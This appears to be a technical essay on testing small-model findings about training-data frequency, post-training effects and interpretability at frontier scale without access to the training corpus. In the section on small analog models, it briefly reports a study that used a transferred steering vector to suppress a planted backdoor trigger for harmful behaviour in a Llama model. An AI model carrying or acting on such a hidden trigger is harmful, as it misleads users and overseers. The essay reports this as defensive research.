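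Making a task rarer often also makes it harder. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) rewrote mathematics problems with longer numbers or in base 2, which can add steps to the calculation. Its counting task separates rarity from difficulty better, because the researchers could swap common fruits for rare ones without making the list longer. They took the fruits' frequencies from the Dolma corpus.

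Practice during post-training could create a frequency effect or remove one. A program can generate as many coded messages as needed and check the answers, so a developer could easily train a model on all 25 shifts. Equal scores across shifts would then result from that practice and be weak evidence about pretraining. The direct control is to test the same model before and after post-training, which outsiders can do only when a developer releases both versions. Outsiders could test a closed model on a cipher invented after its release, perhaps one whose shift changes with each letter. That would rule out practice on that cipher, though not on similar ones.

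A frequency effect can also disappear from a model's answers without any change in how the model represents the task. A model that can decode a common cipher almost immediately might work through a rare one letter by letter and reach the same accuracy. To check, researchers need to compare accuracy on common and rare tasks with reasoning turned off or strictly limited, and compare the number of reasoning tokens used when accuracy is equal. They also need to look at coding agents' working files, since they can't tell from a final Brainfuck program whether the model wrote it directly or generated it with Python.

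### What answers can establish about a closed model

With these controls in place, a consistent advantage for common tasks would be good evidence that training frequency affects what a closed model can do under the tested conditions. It would also support the claim that the effect has the same direction as in small models. Equal scores would be weaker evidence against an effect, especially near 100%, where even a large difference in reliability may not show.

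A model's answers alone aren't enough to establish a frequency threshold. Counts of phrases or repositories in public text only roughly approximate the number of examples a model trained on, and they leave out whatever the developer added in post-training.

Researchers also cannot tell from a model's answers how it represents the task. GPT-4 might have learned separate letter tables for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, or one general rule for shifting letters that it only weakly connects to the instruction "shift by two". Either would fit its scores. Researchers cannot edit internal representations through a closed model's interface, but in an open-weight model they could replace the representation of "thirteen" with that of "two" while the model decodes a message. If the output changed to match a shift of two, that would support the general rule.

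## Separating the effects of pretraining from those of post-training

Most small-model findings concern base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training. Merullo and colleagues fitted their linear maps to base models, and Biderman and colleagues tested memorization in the Pythia base models. Outsiders see GPT-5 and Claude only after heavy post-training. If GPT-5 favours one word over another, the cause could be its pretraining text or something OpenAI rewarded during post-training. Counts from a proxy corpus could help explain the preference only if it came from pretraining.

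Some developers, including Ai2, release copies of a model saved after each training stage, so researchers can check when a behavior or a change in the representations first appears.

### Geometry after each stage

Li and colleagues, who found three phases within pretraining, also followed Tülu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model, through post-training. Ai2 built it from the base version of Llama 3.1 in three stages. The first was instruction tuning. The second was preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The third was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

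They tracked the effective number of dimensions, as they had for pretraining, and how quickly the variation falls off from the strongest direction to the weakest. If σᵢ is the variation along the *i*th strongest direction, then roughly

σᵢ ∝ *i*^(−α)

When α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth as much variation as the first, and when α is 2, it has a hundredth. The effective number of dimensions rose and α fell during instruction tuning and preference tuning, then the reverse happened during reinforcement learning.

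Reinforcement learning also changed which problems the model could solve. After 2,400 steps, it solved more problems from a mathematics competition than its predecessor when both had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when both had 256. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, it will solve an average of 0.3 of them with 16 attempts at each and 1.8 with 256. If reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 10% for one problem and lowers it to zero for the other, the averages become 0.8 with 16 attempts and 1.0 with 256. An outsider who samples a closed model a few times could therefore miss an ability that the base model had.

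The effect of post-training may also depend on how long pretraining lasted. Li and colleagues took checkpoints from the pretraining of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and tuned two versions of each, using a different set of conversations for each version. A language model compared the two versions' answers. With more pretraining, one version's share of wins fell from 14% to 9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the two versions had become easier to tell apart, although one of them might just have got worse. If they are right, the same post-training could change a frontier model more than a small one, because frontier models train on far more text.

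None of this shows what happens to a particular fact. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, its accuracy on science questions fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. Removing only those ten directions hardly affected accuracy. Much of what the model uses to answer is therefore in the weaker directions, and an overall measure of geometry could change a lot while the linear map from countries to capitals stayed usable.

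### More dimensions, less varied answers

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. It compares several post-trained versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The table shows how much diversity changed at each stage, in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set to 100%.

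| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues found that instruction tuning made Olmo 3's answers to the same prompt less diverse, while Li and colleagues found that it increased the effective number of dimensions in Tülu's activations across different prompts. These results are compatible, because a model can represent different prompts more distinctly and still give similar answers each time it sees the same one.

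Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training on different data, so the method alone does not determine where in training diversity falls. Ai2 trained Think to imitate the reasoning of only two other models, and drew Instruct's examples from more sources. But the comparison is partly confounded because Ai2 started Instruct from the instruction-tuned version of Think rather than from the base model.

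Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues considered only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

### Oak, carrot and serendipity

Models from different companies often give the same answer to a question that has many good answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, usually eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

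The word most frequent in ordinary text was the models' favourite answer in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers, although "potato" is the more common word. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have averaged 12% of the answers instead of 63%. Within a category, models did tend to give more frequent words more often, but the correlation was weak (0.30 on average).

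These frequencies are for single words. Merullo and colleagues found that how often two words appear together predicts linear maps better than how often either word appears. Similarly, how often text calls a carrot a vegetable might predict these answers better than the single-word frequencies do.

Parikh gave the same prompts to open models saved after each training stage to find out when the shared answers arise. The score is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is roughly the share of the 105 models' answers that match the one given. A lower score means more conventional answers, and each extra bit means the answers are half as common.

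| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

The largest change came with instruction tuning, but part of that change was the model learning to answer questions at all. Parikh therefore checked the probabilities each model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after instruction tuning. Most of these preferences seem to come from pretraining, and instruction tuning makes the model act on them.

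"Serendipity" is an exception. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never picked it in 199 valid answers, and the instruction-tuned version picked it in 27 of 198. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples. In some of those examples, a made-up tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". Parikh cautions that the comparison of stages is correlational and extends to frontier models only by analogy. Retraining the model without the examples containing the word would be a direct test.

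### Adding examples to the tuning data

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, ran experiments of this kind with metaphors. They first confirmed that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after instruction tuning, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They then tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors avoided the five topics they planned to test and the images they expected the model to choose. The tuned model still favoured particular metaphors for four of the five topics, such as comparing time to a river.

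Next they added one metaphor for each topic. When it was the image the model already used most, its share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it was the sixth most common image, its share was only 1% to 12%. An implausible metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model kept writing about rivers.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. This is too strong, because their model learned the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it. Training ran for up to 15 passes over the data, so the model could have seen even a single copy 15 times. Commercial tuning sets can contain millions of examples and could easily repeat an unusual answer more often than that.

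A base model may also learn a preference from text that people didn't write. The K2 Team puts instruction-style data into pretraining, and recent web pages include text from chatbots. A base model might therefore prefer rivers partly because earlier chatbots did.

A useful control for reinforcement learning is to train a second copy of the model with random rewards, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) does. If both copies change in the same way, the change cannot have come from the content of the real reward, and the model probably had the capability already. This control matters because earlier work on the same family of models found that random rewards produced most of the gain from reinforcement learning.

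### A shared dictionary for two models

Answers alone cannot show whether post-training added new concepts inside a model. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that researchers train on two models at once, usually a base model and its tuned version. For each piece of text, it uses one set of strengths *f* and two sets of directions *d*:

*h*(base) ≈ *b*(base) + *f*₁*d*₁(base) + *f*₂*d*₂(base) + …

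*h*(chat) ≈ *b*(chat) + *f*₁*d*₁(chat) + *f*₂*d*₂(chat) + …

If a feature's direction has a length near zero in the base model but not in the chat model, the feature looks like a product of post-training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features are in fact present in both models. The cause is the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. For each feature, the original crosscoder adds

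*f* × (|*d*(base)| + |*d*(chat)|)

to the training error, which can mislead researchers in two ways.

The first is shrinkage. In a simplified case with *f* fixed at 1, suppose a concept has strength *a* in one model, and the crosscoder is trained to find the length *x* that minimises (*a* − *x*)² + λ*x*. That length is *a* − λ/2, or zero if *a* − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 3, a concept of strength 10 in the chat model gets a length of 8.5, but the same concept with strength 1 in the base model gets zero. The concept then looks new, although post-training only made it stronger.

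The second is decoupling, in which the crosscoder lists one concept twice, as something the base model lost and something the chat model gained. This can happen because the penalty for one shared feature, *f*|*d*(base)| + *f*|*d*(chat)|, is the same as the penalty for two separate features, one for each model, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind that pointed in exactly the same direction.

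They built a test to catch both errors. It finds the multiple of a feature's chat-model direction that best fits the base model's activations, then divides it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed a version of this test. A crosscoder that limits the number of active features directly, without penalising length, largely avoided the problem.

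The features that passed mostly concern how to respond. Some are active when a user asks for something harmful, states something false or asks about the model's own feelings. About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. This is some evidence that chat tuning leaves the representation of France and Paris mostly unchanged, but the researchers did not set out to test facts.

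They also checked whether the features affect behaviour. They added the more chat-specific half of the features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 50% of the gap in next-token probabilities near the start of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half. Even adding every feature closed only 59% of the gap over full replies.

The main results come from a middle layer of a two-billion-parameter model. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that an ordinary crosscoder also does not enforce the split between shared and model-specific features during training. Researchers infer the split afterwards from the lengths of each feature's decoder vectors.

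### Goblins in GPT-5

Post-training can also produce effects that seem to come from the pretraining corpus. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the rise to a post-training reward. An outsider with a proxy corpus might have concluded that the company had added more fantasy fiction or gaming forums to the training text.

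ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. This fits either explanation, because the personality came with instructions to use playful language, and playful writing on the web may also mention goblins more often.

The training records are better evidence. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that contained them. The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

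The habit could then pass from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as instruction-tuning examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 reduced these mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

This is strong evidence that post-training amplified the habit, but it does not explain why the model wrote about goblins at all. A reward can reinforce only what a model already produces at least occasionally, and that initial tendency could have come from pretraining. OpenAI also does not report training a copy without the reward, and it gives the rise in percentages without saying how common mentions of goblins were before.

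Other verbal habits are less well understood. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that Juzek and Ward investigated why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and found no evidence that the raw training data was responsible. Their results are consistent with training on human preferences being the cause, but do not establish it.

### Reasoning words in gpt-oss

The long embeddings in gpt-oss are just as ambiguous. The longest English ones include " code", " logic", " accordingly", "Moreover" and " thereby". These words could be common in the scientific and programming text that OpenAI emphasised in pretraining. They are also common in step-by-step reasoning, so reinforcement learning at the end of training could have lengthened their embeddings while weight decay shrank the rest.

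The second explanation works only if the updates were fairly large. In a common training method, each step shrinks an embedding by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. With a learning rate of one in a million and a decay setting of 0.1, for example, 10,000 steps would shrink it by only 0.1%. Decay at that rate could not explain why " accordingly" has a length of 247 while many other tokens are near 200, but OpenAI has not published its settings.

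Without a base version of gpt-oss, outsiders cannot tell when the difference arose. Researchers could still measure the same tokens in Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning. If their embeddings hardly changed, late training would become a less likely explanation for gpt-oss as well, though OpenAI may have used far more reinforcement learning than Ai2.

### Designs with and without a base model

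| Design | Needs a base model | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies saved after each stage | Yes | When a habit appears | Whether the data or the method caused it |
| Several post-training runs from one base | Yes | The effect of a different recipe | Which part of the recipe mattered |
| Adding or removing chosen examples | Yes | A cause, in that model | Whether a larger model would respond the same way |
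| Crosscoder | Yes, to separate stages | Which features may be new | Whether an old feature merely changed its use |
| Sibling models with a shared base | No, but outsiders must know that it is shared | Which differences arose later | The source of what the siblings have in common |
| Successive versions | No | When the product changed | Whether the base, the post-training or the settings changed |
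| Facts absent from post-training | No | That the knowledge came from pretraining | How post-training changed its form or use |

Adding or removing training examples gives the strongest evidence, though only the developer can do this with a closed model. A crosscoder can compare two unrelated models, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. But a feature that only one of them has could come from any stage of training.

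DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, so differences between them must come from later training. Parikh's scores for them are 1.61 and 3.23 bits, which means V3.2's answers are far less conventional. However, V3.2 also had some continued training that may not count as post-training. Reducing the randomness in sampling shrinks the gap from 1.62 bits to 0.55, so much of it comes from how widely the models sample. For closed models, outsiders usually have to rely on the developer to say which versions share a base.

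Comparisons of successive versions are easier to run but less reliable. Across six major developers, Parikh found only a weak tendency for later releases to give more conventional answers (a correlation of −0.27 between release order and score). DeepSeek's scores rose in some releases and fell in others, and several fifth-generation Claude models gave less conventional answers than the late fourth-generation ones. When small and large models were compared separately, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, so a change in the default reasoning setting could look like a change in training.

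A closed model's recall of obscure facts is the best remaining evidence about its pretraining. OpenAI is unlikely to have taught GPT-5 the founding years of hundreds of small museums during post-training, so if GPT-5 can recall them, it probably learned them earlier. But post-training can change how steeply accuracy falls as facts get rarer. Say a model answers 90% of common questions and 30% of rare ones correctly, and the developer then trains it to decline when it is unsure. If it now declines half the rare questions it would have got right, and its accuracy on common questions stays the same, the gap grows from 60 points to 75 even though the model's knowledge has not changed.

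Outsiders also cannot confirm that a fact was absent from a closed model's post-training data, but they can for Olmo 3 because Ai2 publishes the data for both stages. Researchers could choose facts whose paired names never appear together in the post-training data, fit linear maps to the base model and to each later version, and compare the causality scores. If the scores stayed the same, post-training would be less likely to make Merullo and colleagues' findings fail in a frontier model.

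## Ways to test small-model findings at frontier scale without the corpus

Ai2 publishes the data researchers would need to run that test on Olmo 3. Developers of closed models are unlikely to do the same, so outsiders need tests that work without the corpus. Some of these tests need a developer's help, for example by releasing a small model or answering queries about the data. Others use only public models and text, but leave more unknown.

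### Small models made with the same recipe

In *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the AI company Martian propose legally requiring any company that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The company would train the analog on the same data as the original, then post-train it to imitate the original. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters, so a one-trillion-parameter model would need an analog with 5 billion to 50 billion parameters.

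The company would have to describe the training data only in general terms, so researchers still could not count co-occurrences, as with an open-weight model.

Upadhyay and colleagues give two reasons to expect findings from an analog to hold in the original. One is Huh and colleagues' hypothesis that models' representations become more alike as the models get larger. The other is that capabilities improve smoothly with size, so a large model's capabilities should be mostly predictable from smaller models.

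Neither reason is enough for frequency thresholds. Two models can place the same items near each other without sharing a linear map from countries to capitals. A smooth trend can also add up to a large change. Pythia models in the size range proposed for analogs did not memorize 60% to 80% of the sequences that the largest one memorized. Gemma 3's truth direction reversed during some conversations, but the reversal hardly appeared in the smallest model, even though that model is larger relative to the full-size one than an analog would be.

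The most direct evidence in the proposal concerns steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Upadhyay and colleagues report that an earlier study led by their co-author Narmeen Oozeer transferred a vector from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to a three-billion-parameter Llama model. After the transfer, a planted trigger for harmful behaviour in the Llama model worked less than 5% of the time, down from nearly 100%. The Llama model was six times as large as the Qwen model, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. The transfer also required a small network fitted to both models' activations, which outsiders could not build for a closed model. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale.

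They estimate that an analog with eight billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. That estimate looks too low if the analog trains on all the same text as the original, because an analog of a dense model would then need about 0.5% to 5% of the original's computing. A second analog might still be worth the money, because with one at each end of the permitted size range, researchers could see how a finding changes over a tenfold increase in size on the developer's own data.

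### Predicting the next size

Researchers can also measure an effect in open-data models of several sizes, fit a curve, publish a prediction for the next size, and then test it. This needs no help from closed developers, but it can't test predictions beyond the size of the largest open-data model.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, carried out most of these steps for models built to be easier to interpret. Their models at the company Guide Labs have an extra layer that represents about 33,000 named concepts, along with unnamed ones that the model learns for itself. The team trained small versions at four computing budgets, with four to six sizes at each, and fitted

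*m*(*C*) = *e* ± *AC*^(−β)

*m* is a measure of interpretability, *C* is the amount of computing used for training, and *e* is the value that *m* approaches as *C* grows without limit. A second formula replaced *C* with separate terms for parameters and training tokens. They used both formulas to predict the results for Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to fill in hidden tokens.

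| Measure | Predicted from computing | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Share of the output that passes through concepts (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and related words, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

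Three of the four predictions came close under either formula. The exception was the overlap between concepts, where the formula that fitted the small models better made the worse prediction. It accounted for 94% of the variation among the small models, compared with 75% for the simpler formula, but the overlap measured in Steerling was 2.5 times what it predicted. The simpler formula predicted too much overlap, but its error was smaller. A good fit to small models is therefore weak evidence that a formula will hold for larger ones.

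Madsen and colleagues also predicted Steerling's error on held-out text. A formula that let the error level off gave 2.61, close to the measured 2.72, while a straight line on logarithmic axes gave about 2.25. This matters for frequency thresholds because the forecast of about 40 co-occurrences at 700 billion parameters also came from a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The team left Steerling out of the fits but published the predictions and results together, so readers cannot confirm that the team chose the formulas before seeing the results. The small models trained only on real web text, while about 40% of Steerling's pretraining text was synthetic web text. This difference makes the successful predictions more impressive and the failed one harder to explain. All four measures depend on the extra layer, which ordinary models lack, so the study supports the ladder as a method but does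 not show how thresholds change.

K2-Horizon could extend tests for thresholds to 375 billion parameters. Researchers should not use total compute as the only measure of scale, because Madsen and colleagues found that concept overlap depended mainly on the number of parameters, while the match with related words depended mainly on the number of training tokens. A threshold could depend on both, and K2-Horizon's checkpoints would help separate their effects.

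### Testing a proxy corpus where the counts are known

Anyone can count terms in public text. WIMBD, the tool that Merullo and colleagues used for GPT-J, searches whole documents in collections such as Dolma and the Pile. A second tool, infini-gram, also covers C4, RedPajama and the training data for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

However, infini-gram can undercount co-occurrences. According to its *API Endpoint*, the tool counts two terms as co-occurring only if they are within 100 tokens of each other, a limit that users can raise to 1,000, so it would miss two names at opposite ends of a long training sequence. If either term has more than 50,000 matches, the tool estimates the count from a random sample of documents and can return zero even for a pair such as "birds" and "oil". Users can raise that threshold to 500,000, but the tool can still miss a rare pair that includes a very common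 name.

Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, is closer to the raw material that many developers use. But the same page can appear in several releases, and developers remove duplicates and filter out whole classes of pages. A raw count could therefore rank heavily copied text far too high.

Researchers can measure these errors by treating a known corpus as secret. They could count pairs of names in C4, which has 198 billion tokens, and multiply by 13 to estimate the counts in Dolma's 2.6 trillion. They would then compare the estimates with the true counts, separately for common and rare pairs, and repeat Merullo and colleagues' analysis of OLMo-7B using only the estimates to see whether the threshold still came out near 1,000. Researchers should first remove any documents that the two collections share, because the overlap would make the estimates look too accurate.

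The same exercise shows how much a poor proxy would weaken a real effect. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to causality, then roughly

*r*(proxy, causality) = *r*(true count, causality) × *r*(proxy, true count)

If a proxy correlated at 0.9 with the true counts, Merullo and colleagues' correlation of 0.82 would fall to 0.74, even if the model were the same. A somewhat weaker correlation in a model with a secret corpus is therefore expected, and is not evidence that the effect fades with model size.

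A proxy that works for Dolma could still fail for a newer corpus full of synthetic text, so K2-Horizon would be a harder and more relevant test.

### Sibling models and dated facts

Developers often release one model in several sizes. If all the sizes trained on the same text, the count for France and Paris is the same for each, even though outsiders do not know it. Researchers can therefore compare thresholds across sizes without the corpus.

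Suppose the true counts are *k* times the proxy counts, and *k* is unknown. If the smaller model needs a proxy count of 500 for a reliable linear map and the larger one needs 50, then

*T*(small) / *T*(large) = 500*k* / 50*k* = 10

The unknown *k* cancels. Researchers could try this on the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 without Meta's help, but only Meta can confirm that the training text was the same. A developer may also train a small model on a larger sibling's outputs, in which case the two models' counts would differ. With closed siblings, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, outsiders could compare only the models' answers.

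Facts with a known starting date provide another natural experiment. No text could name a product's maker before the product's announcement. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* lets users count a keyword by year across 1.36 billion articles from ten years. The count for a new product's name is an upper limit on how many of those articles mention both the product and its maker. Researchers could compare products that received similar monthly coverage but appeared 2 and 20 months before a model's cutoff. Products announced after the cutoff would be a control with a true count of zero.

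But age changes more than the count. An older product is more likely to have a Wikipedia page, which a developer may train on several times. Most news coverage may also come in a product's first week. Cutoffs are vague too. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a crawling period that ends around May 2026, but a latest collection date of 6 August for some of the data. Dated facts can show whether more coverage goes with better recall, but only roughly how much coverage is enough.

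### Asking the developer for counts

A developer could let outsiders submit pairs of names, then report each pair's count in the training data as a range. The ranges would have to be fairly narrow. If they grew tenfold at each step, the thresholds of the two OLMo models would both fall between 1,000 and 10,000, so ranges that double at each step would be more useful.

The developer would also have to say whether it counts within training sequences or whole documents, and whether a document used four times in training counts once or four times. To check the answers, outsiders could include invented names, which should return zero, but they still could not detect carefully falsified counts. An independent evaluator working inside the company could run the search instead, so that outsiders would not have to rely on the company's word.

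Unlimited queries might expose personal data or reveal which publishers a company has paid. Limiting queries to a fixed public list of facts would reduce both risks, and Merullo and colleagues' list of about 10,000 names would be a reasonable start.

In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission makes a much narrower recommendation, that companies tell copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used material from particular websites. This is voluntary, and the answer need not include a count. The Commission's AI Office does not check whether a company used a particular work.

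The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, from pretraining to post-training. Developers must name large public datasets and describe the most important websites they crawled, but they do not have to disclose the proportions of the mixture. They report the amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

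OpenAI chose the top range for GPT-6 Astra. It names Common Crawl as a source without saying which release, and gives only categories for the websites it crawled, such as patent repositories and government resources. It also says that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 wrote some of the synthetic data.

The ranges are too broad to convert a proxy's estimate into a count. The top range has no upper limit, so if France and Paris co-occur once in every million tokens, a corpus in that range could contain any number of co-occurrences above 10 million. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* places that model's corpus in the top range. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the summary for SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters, gives the same range.

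Other developers' summaries have similar gaps. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. By December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, using a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). These grades are based on the needs of copyright holders and others with legal rights. The summaries can help someone choosing a proxy corpus decide which kinds of text to include, but not how much of each.

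### A protocol for the co-occurrence threshold

Merullo and colleagues' threshold is a good finding to test this way because it makes a numerical prediction. Researchers should publish that prediction before anyone fits linear maps in the largest K2-Horizon model. The curve through the two OLMo models is

*T* = 1,000 × (*P* / 7)^(−0.71)

with *P* in billions of parameters. Using all 375 billion parameters gives a threshold of about 59 co-occurrences, and using the 23 billion active for each token gives about 430. If each OLMo threshold could be off by 25%, the ranges are roughly 15 to 210 and 235 to 730. They do not overlap, so the result could help settle which parameter count to use. These numbers are only illustrative, though, because K2-Horizon has a different training recipe. The real prediction should come from a curve refitted to its smaller models, and should allow for the threshold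 to level off.

The test needs facts from several dozen relations with average co-occurrence counts from about 10 to 10,000, most of them near the predicted thresholds. If K2-Horizon's text had the same mixture as OLMo's, stars and their constellations would co-occur about 160 times on average in the largest model's training data, so that relation should be included. Each relation should have many possible answers that begin with different tokens. Some relations should have equally common names but different co-occurrence counts, to separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of name frequency. Every model should get the same examples, including any that it answers incorrectly.

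*The measurements.* What researchers can measure depends on their access:

| Access | Example | Source of counts | Measurement | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-data model | K2-Horizon | Pretraining corpus | Causality score | The number, the formula and the direction of the effect |
| Open-weight model | Llama 3.1 | Validated proxy | Causality score | The direction, and the ratio of thresholds if siblings share their data |
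| Closed model, outsiders alone | GPT-6 Astra | Validated proxy | Accuracy of answers | Whether common facts are easier to recall |
| Closed model, with the developer's help | GPT-6 Astra | Count ranges from the developer | Causality scores from the developer | The number and direction, and the formula if the developer discloses the model's size |

In the last case, the developer would fit the maps itself and release one score and one count range per relation. These figures would reveal far less than the weights or the corpus.

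As a control, researchers should refit each map after shuffling the answers among the subjects. If the shuffled map still scores well, the test is too easy. They should also use base models where they can, search the same proportion of layers in each model, and repeat any proxy-based result with a second proxy. If an edit through the linear map fails, it could mean that the map is bad or that editing at that layer does not work. To find out which, researchers can replace the whole representation of Miles Davis with that of Cat Stevens. If this swap changes the answer to "guitar" when the linear edit did not, the model uses the representation, but one linear map does not capture the relation.

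*Results that would refute transfer.* A threshold of 200 in the largest K2-Horizon model would refute the claim that the same number holds at every size. A threshold outside the published range would refute the formula, or at least that version of it. To refute the direction of the effect, researchers would have to find that causality rises with co-occurrence in the seven-billion-parameter model but not in the largest one, for the same relations and with the swap working in both. If every relation scored near 100% in the largest model, the threshold might be below the co-occurrence count of the rarest relation tested, and researchers would need to test rarer ones.

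Outsiders could not refute the finding for GPT-6 Astra by asking it questions, because a model can recall a fact without a linear map. They would need OpenAI's scores. The small-model finding would not hold for Astra if relations with tens of thousands of co-occurrences had no better maps than relations with a few dozen, provided that both groups scored well below 100%, Astra answered the questions correctly, and the swap worked.
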